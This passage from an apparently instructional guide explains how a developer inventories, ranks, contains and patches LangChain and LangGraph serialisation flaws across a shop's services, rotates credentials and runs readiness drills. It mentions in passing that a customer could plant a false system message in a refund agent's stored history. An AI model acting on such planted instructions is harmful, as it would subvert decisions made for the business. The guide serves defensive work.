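| PYSEC-2026-373 | Fixed | Not in range (wrong) | Affected |
| Microsoft's query | Flagged through `langchain` (wrong) | Flagged | Flagged |

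The query can also miss installations. It converts the third part of a 0.3 version to a number, which fails for a pre-release such as 0.3.34rc1. Defender detects packages in the cloud only under certain paid plans, and packages in the company's code only if it is connected to that code, so an empty result may only mean that Defender wasn't scanning. To fix the name filter, the developer should first list the distinct software names that contain "langchain", then restrict the query to the one her inventory uses for `langchain-core`. For the May flaw, she must also change the version limits.

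Similar names cause further errors. The JavaScript edition is `@langchain/core`, and Averlon's *CVE-2025-68665* gives its fixed versions as 0.3.80 and 1.1.8. Version 0.3.80 is therefore safe from the JavaScript flaw, but the Python package with the same version number still has the Python flaw. Averlon's heading uses the Python package's name for the JavaScript flaw. Many vulnerability records identify products by a CPE, an older naming scheme, and somebody has to link each CPE to a package URL. GCVE's *Langchain Core*, an entry in a public directory of these names, has no such link yet, so a tool that relies on it has no confirmed package to match.

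When records conflict, the developer should start with the maintainers' advisory. GitLab, another code-hosting company with an advisory database, lists the same version ranges for the December flaw. She can also run the shop's round-trip tests on a disputed version.

### LangGraph's four packages

LangGraph users have to check more than one version number, because its maintainers spread the fixes over four packages:

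| Flaw | Package | First fixed version |
| - | - | - |
| Code execution from JSON checkpoints (2025) | `langgraph-checkpoint` | 3.0.0 |
| Search in the SQLite checkpointer | `langgraph-checkpoint-sqlite` | 3.0.1 |
| Search in the Redis checkpointer | `langgraph-checkpoint-redis` | 1.0.2 |
| Pickle in the cache | `langgraph-checkpoint` | 4.0.0 |
| MessagePack checkpoints (CVE-2026-28277) | `langgraph` and `langgraph-checkpoint` | 1.0.10 and 4.0.1 |
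| Later flaw in JSON checkpoints (CVE-2026-48775) | `langgraph-checkpoint` | 4.1.1 |

The MessagePack row names two packages because the sources differ. GitHub's advisory, which GCVE's *GHSA-G48C-2WQR-H844* (2026) reproduces, names only `langgraph` 1.0.10. Porat gives that version in his summary but `langgraph-checkpoint` 4.0.1 in his timeline. The version of `langgraph-checkpoint` matters because that package contains the serialiser, and updating `langgraph` does not necessarily update it. Mintlify's *Installation*, a guide from the time of version 1.0.10, says `langgraph` accepted any `langgraph-checkpoint` from 2.1.0 up to 5.0.0.

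Suppose the support assistant has `langgraph` 1.0.10 and `langgraph-checkpoint` 3.0.1. A scanner that follows GitHub's advisory would report the flaw as fixed, although the old serialiser is still in use. Turning on strict mode would presumably have no effect, since the old package predates the setting.

The fix, `langgraph` 1.0.10, came out on 27 February 2026, six days before the advisory, according to the release history in CERN's *langgraph 1.2.24* (2026), but some accounts say there is no fix. The official record, MITRE's *CVE-2026-28277* (2026), states that "No known patch is public", and Action1's *CVE-2026-28277* repeats the claim. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-83* (2026) contains the same sentence next to a range that ends at a fixed version. OSV's *CVE-2026-28277* (2026), modified as recently as October, lists 1.0.10 and several later versions as affected. A team that believed the official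 record might have switched off a service when it could have updated it instead.

As with LangChain, a later flaw affects services that had already been updated once. The staff help desk has `langgraph-checkpoint` 4.0.1, which was recent enough in March, but GitLab's *CVE-2026-48775* (2026), dated 25 June, lists all versions before 4.1.1 as affected.

Moving the support assistant to `langgraph` 1.2.24 would solve most of this. That release requires `langgraph-checkpoint` 4.3.0 or later and `langchain-core` 1.4.7 or later, so installing it also brings in the LangGraph fixes and both LangChain fixes. The upgrade does not update the separate SQLite and Redis packages. The developer still has to turn on strict mode, and upgrading across so many versions needs more testing than a small upgrade.

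### Ranking by exposure

Six services run a `langchain-core` version with at least one of the two flaws. The developer can rank them by whether hostile data can reach the vulnerable code, who can send it, and what the process can access. This order is more useful than one based on severity scores, where every service with the December flaw (9.3) would come before the returns portal, which has only the May flaw (8.2).

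| Service | Route to a flaw | Who could use it | What is at stake | Order |
| - | - | - | - | - |
| Product adviser | Passes JSON from the browser to LangChain and streams with `astream_events(version="v1")` | Anyone | OpenAI key, customer database | 1 |
| Returns portal | Passes JSON to LangChain and keeps history with `RunnableWithMessageHistory` | Any customer | Refund decisions, payment provider's key | 2 |
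| Invoice reader | Saves whole model replies and reloads them with `loads()` | Anyone who can email an invoice | Accounting password | 3 |
| Marketing notebook | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | 4, until somebody looks |
| Support assistant | None found for the LangChain flaws | – | Five secrets | Next routine update |
| Complaints job | None found | – | OpenAI key | Next routine update |

The returns portal should be fixed first, because a customer could plant a false instruction in the history of an agent that decides on refunds. The complaints job has the higher-scoring flaw, but it never rebuilds LangChain objects from stored data.

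The invoice reader does not meet all four conditions of the May advisory, because it uses none of the old features the advisory names. It still needs the May release, because that release also closed a gap in the escaping used by `dumps()` and `loads()`. The developer would miss this if she checked only the four conditions.

Scores also depend on who calculates them, as they did for the Llama flaw. GitHub scored the LangGraph MessagePack flaw 6.8, or "medium", because it assumed an attacker would have to be on a nearby network. The score in the Python community's record is 7.2, or "high", and the only difference is that it allows for an attacker anywhere.

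CISA adds three judgements to some CVE records: whether anyone is exploiting the flaw, whether attackers could automate attacks, and how much control the flaw gives them. MITRE's record for the LangGraph flaw lists these as "none", "no" and "total". CISA rated the impact of LangChain's May flaw "partial", although that flaw has a higher score than LangGraph's. These judgements are more informative than a single score, but they don't account for how the shop uses the affected software.

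Judging exposure takes time, and the developer may overlook a route. With eight services, updating everything could be quicker than arguing about the order. She should therefore use the ranking only to decide which services to handle first. Services with no known route still get the fix, and any service whose exposure is unknown counts as exposed until somebody has checked it.

### Containing and updating

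An attack through the May flaw needs all four of its conditions, so removing any one stops it. The returns portal can reduce each request to plain text before calling LangChain, which takes a few lines of code and no new packages. The product adviser can do the same, but because of the December flaw it should also move to version 2 of `astream_events`. If that takes more than an hour or so, switching the adviser off is safer. The invoice reader can stop processing new invoices for the day.

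For each package, the developer should choose a version that fixes every known flaw, not just the one in the latest notice. For these two flaws, that means 0.3.85 or later on the older line and 1.3.3 or later on the newer one. She should check the chosen version against the current advisories before installing it, because 1.2.5 was the right choice in December but no longer fixed every known flaw by May.

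LangChain deprecated the history feature that the returns portal uses as part of the May fix, so replacing it is a separate job. The plain-text check should stay in place until the replacement is finished, and preferably afterwards.

Then she restarts each service and checks the installed version inside the running container, because updating the requirements file doesn't guarantee that the container has the new version. Finally, she repeats the original search. If it still finds an affected version in a service, she may have missed a second copy.

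### The vulnerable window

Installing a fix doesn't show whether anyone exploited the flaw beforehand. For Semantic Kernel, Microsoft tells users to define a vulnerable window for each deployment, from when they deployed an affected version until they installed the fixed one. Since a Python process can keep running old code after an update, it is safer to end the window when the process restarts.

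The exposure window begins when the vulnerable software is deployed, which may be long before the advisory is published. Suppose the returns portal went live on 1 September 2025, moved to `langchain-core` 0.3.81 on 5 January 2026, and receives the May fix on 1 December 2026. It would have been exposed to the December flaw for 126 days and to the May flaw for 456. Microsoft's sample searches for Semantic Kernel look back 30 days, which would cover less than 7% of the longer period. If the shop keeps logs for only 90 days, it cannot investigate anything that happened earlier.

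To check whether an agent's process ran something unexpected, Microsoft recommends looking for suspicious programs it started, outbound connections, or files that would let an attacker return. Microsoft's searches find an agent only if "semantic kernel" appears in the command that started the process or in its folder path, so they could miss one started with `python app.py`.

These signs suit flaws that run code on the host. An attacker who uses the December LangChain flaw to read an API key may not start any program at all. Microsoft suggests watching for attempts to read sensitive environment variables, but a process reading its own variables usually leaves no trace in system logs. For the LangChain flaws, the developer would learn more from:

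- stored conversations and traces that contain an `lc` key where she expects ordinary data
- system messages that the shop's own code did not write
- connections to unfamiliar addresses soon after a model call
- use of the shop's API keys at odd times or from unknown addresses, in the providers' own logs

She should also clean up what she finds, because the update doesn't remove any system message a customer has already planted in the returns portal's history.

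### Replacing credentials

If the search turns up something suspicious, Microsoft advises treating the whole host as possibly compromised and replacing every credential the agent could access. With 90 days of logs for a 456-day window, a search that finds nothing provides little evidence about the first year.

The shop should replace the product adviser's OpenAI key and database password even without evidence of theft, because anyone on the internet could have reached the flaw, a theft might have left no trace, and creating a new key takes minutes. The complaints job's credentials can be replaced on the usual schedule, because the developer found no way to reach the flaw there.

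She should contain or update the service before issuing a new key, because an attacker can steal the new key too while the flaw is still open. If there are signs that somebody is already using a stolen key, she should cancel it immediately and accept that the service will stop. In either case, she has to cancel the old key as well as issue a new one.

### Exceptions

The marketing notebook turns out to belong to a small analytics team. LangChain published no fix for the 0.1 line, so the team would have to move to 0.3 or later, and its reports stop working when it tries. The shop can let the notebook run for a while if it records the decision:

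| Field | Entry |
| - | - |
| Service and flaws | Marketing notebook, `langchain-core` 0.1.53, both LangChain flaws |
| Reason | The reporting code does not run on 0.3 |
| Protection until then | No internet access, no company credentials, no customer data |
| Owner | Analytics team |
| End date | 15 January 2027 |
| If still unfixed | The web team switches it off |

The protection has to be in place before anyone approves the exception. The last row matters because people tend to postpone an end date when missing it has no consequence.

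"Not exposed" decisions should also be recorded, with the reason. The complaints job is safe from the LangChain flaws only because it does not reload stored objects. If a developer later adds a conversation history, that reason no longer holds, and the build rule that searches for risky settings should direct the developer to the record.

### When the release itself is malicious

Most of these steps change when an attacker has published the version in question, as happened to LiteLLM:

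| Step | Flaw in a legitimate release | Malicious release |
| - | - | - |
| Identify | Find services that run an affected version now | Find every machine that installed the version at any time, including laptops and build servers |
| Judge exposure | Ask whether hostile data can reach the flaw | Ask whether the harmful code ran, and assume it did if nobody can tell |
| Contain | Block the vulnerable feature | Disconnect the machine and stop builds that could install the version again |
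| Update | Install the fixed version | Return to a version from before the attack, on a rebuilt machine |
| Vulnerable window | Ends when the fixed version is running | Ends when the last stolen credential stops working |
| Credentials | Replace those an attacker could have reached | Replace all that the machine could access, immediately |

Even if a company removes a malicious package within ten minutes, an intruder with a stolen password that hasn't been changed could still be in its cloud account a week later.

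The inventory of current versions is also much less useful. If a nightly build installed the malicious version on Tuesday and a clean one on Wednesday, a search on Thursday finds nothing. The shop needs old build logs, earlier SBOMs or its mirror's download records to find Tuesday's install. It should issue new credentials from a machine that never had the package, because malware still running on an affected machine could copy the new ones too.

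### Measuring readiness

A company can find out how well it would cope by timing itself:

| Measure | Clock starts | Clock stops |
| - | - | - |
| Complete list of affected services | Publication of the advisory | The list contains every affected service |
| Containment | Publication | No exposed service is reachable through the flaw |
| Closure | Publication | Every service has a fix or a dated exception |
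| Credential replacement | Decision to replace | The old credentials no longer work |

Response times should be measured from an advisory's publication, not from when somebody opens the email, because attackers can act as soon as it is published. GitHub published the advisory on the May flaw at 23:07 UTC on a Friday, so a team that first read it at 09:00 on Monday had already lost about 58 hours. Sysdig's decoy servers received their first probes between about 4 and 20 hours after an advisory. A team should therefore aim to list its internet-facing services within a few hours, even at weekends. For a library that outsiders cannot find by scanning, a day is probably enough.

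Two other numbers are worth tracking: how many exceptions have passed their end date, and how much of each vulnerable window the logs cover.

Nobody can tell during a real incident whether a list is complete, so the first measure needs a drill. The organiser picks an old advisory, works out the right answer by running `pip list` in every environment, and adds a harmless test service that uses an affected version and is missing from the inventory. Then she sends the advisory to the team without warning.

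Suppose she uses the May flaw, and the right answer is the six services in the table plus the planted one. After 40 minutes the team returns seven names, which is the right number, but only five of them are correct. The team missed the notebook and the planted service, and a loose name filter added two services that were already fixed. The team finds the last missing service after three hours and ten minutes, and that is the time to record.

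The drill should continue past the list. The team replaces one real API key and confirms that the old key no longer works, which often reveals a forgotten program that was still using the old key. The team also tries to retrieve logs from the first week of the vulnerable period. In a second drill, the organiser can send PYSEC-2026-373 instead of the maintainers' advisory and see whether anyone notices that the product adviser is missing.
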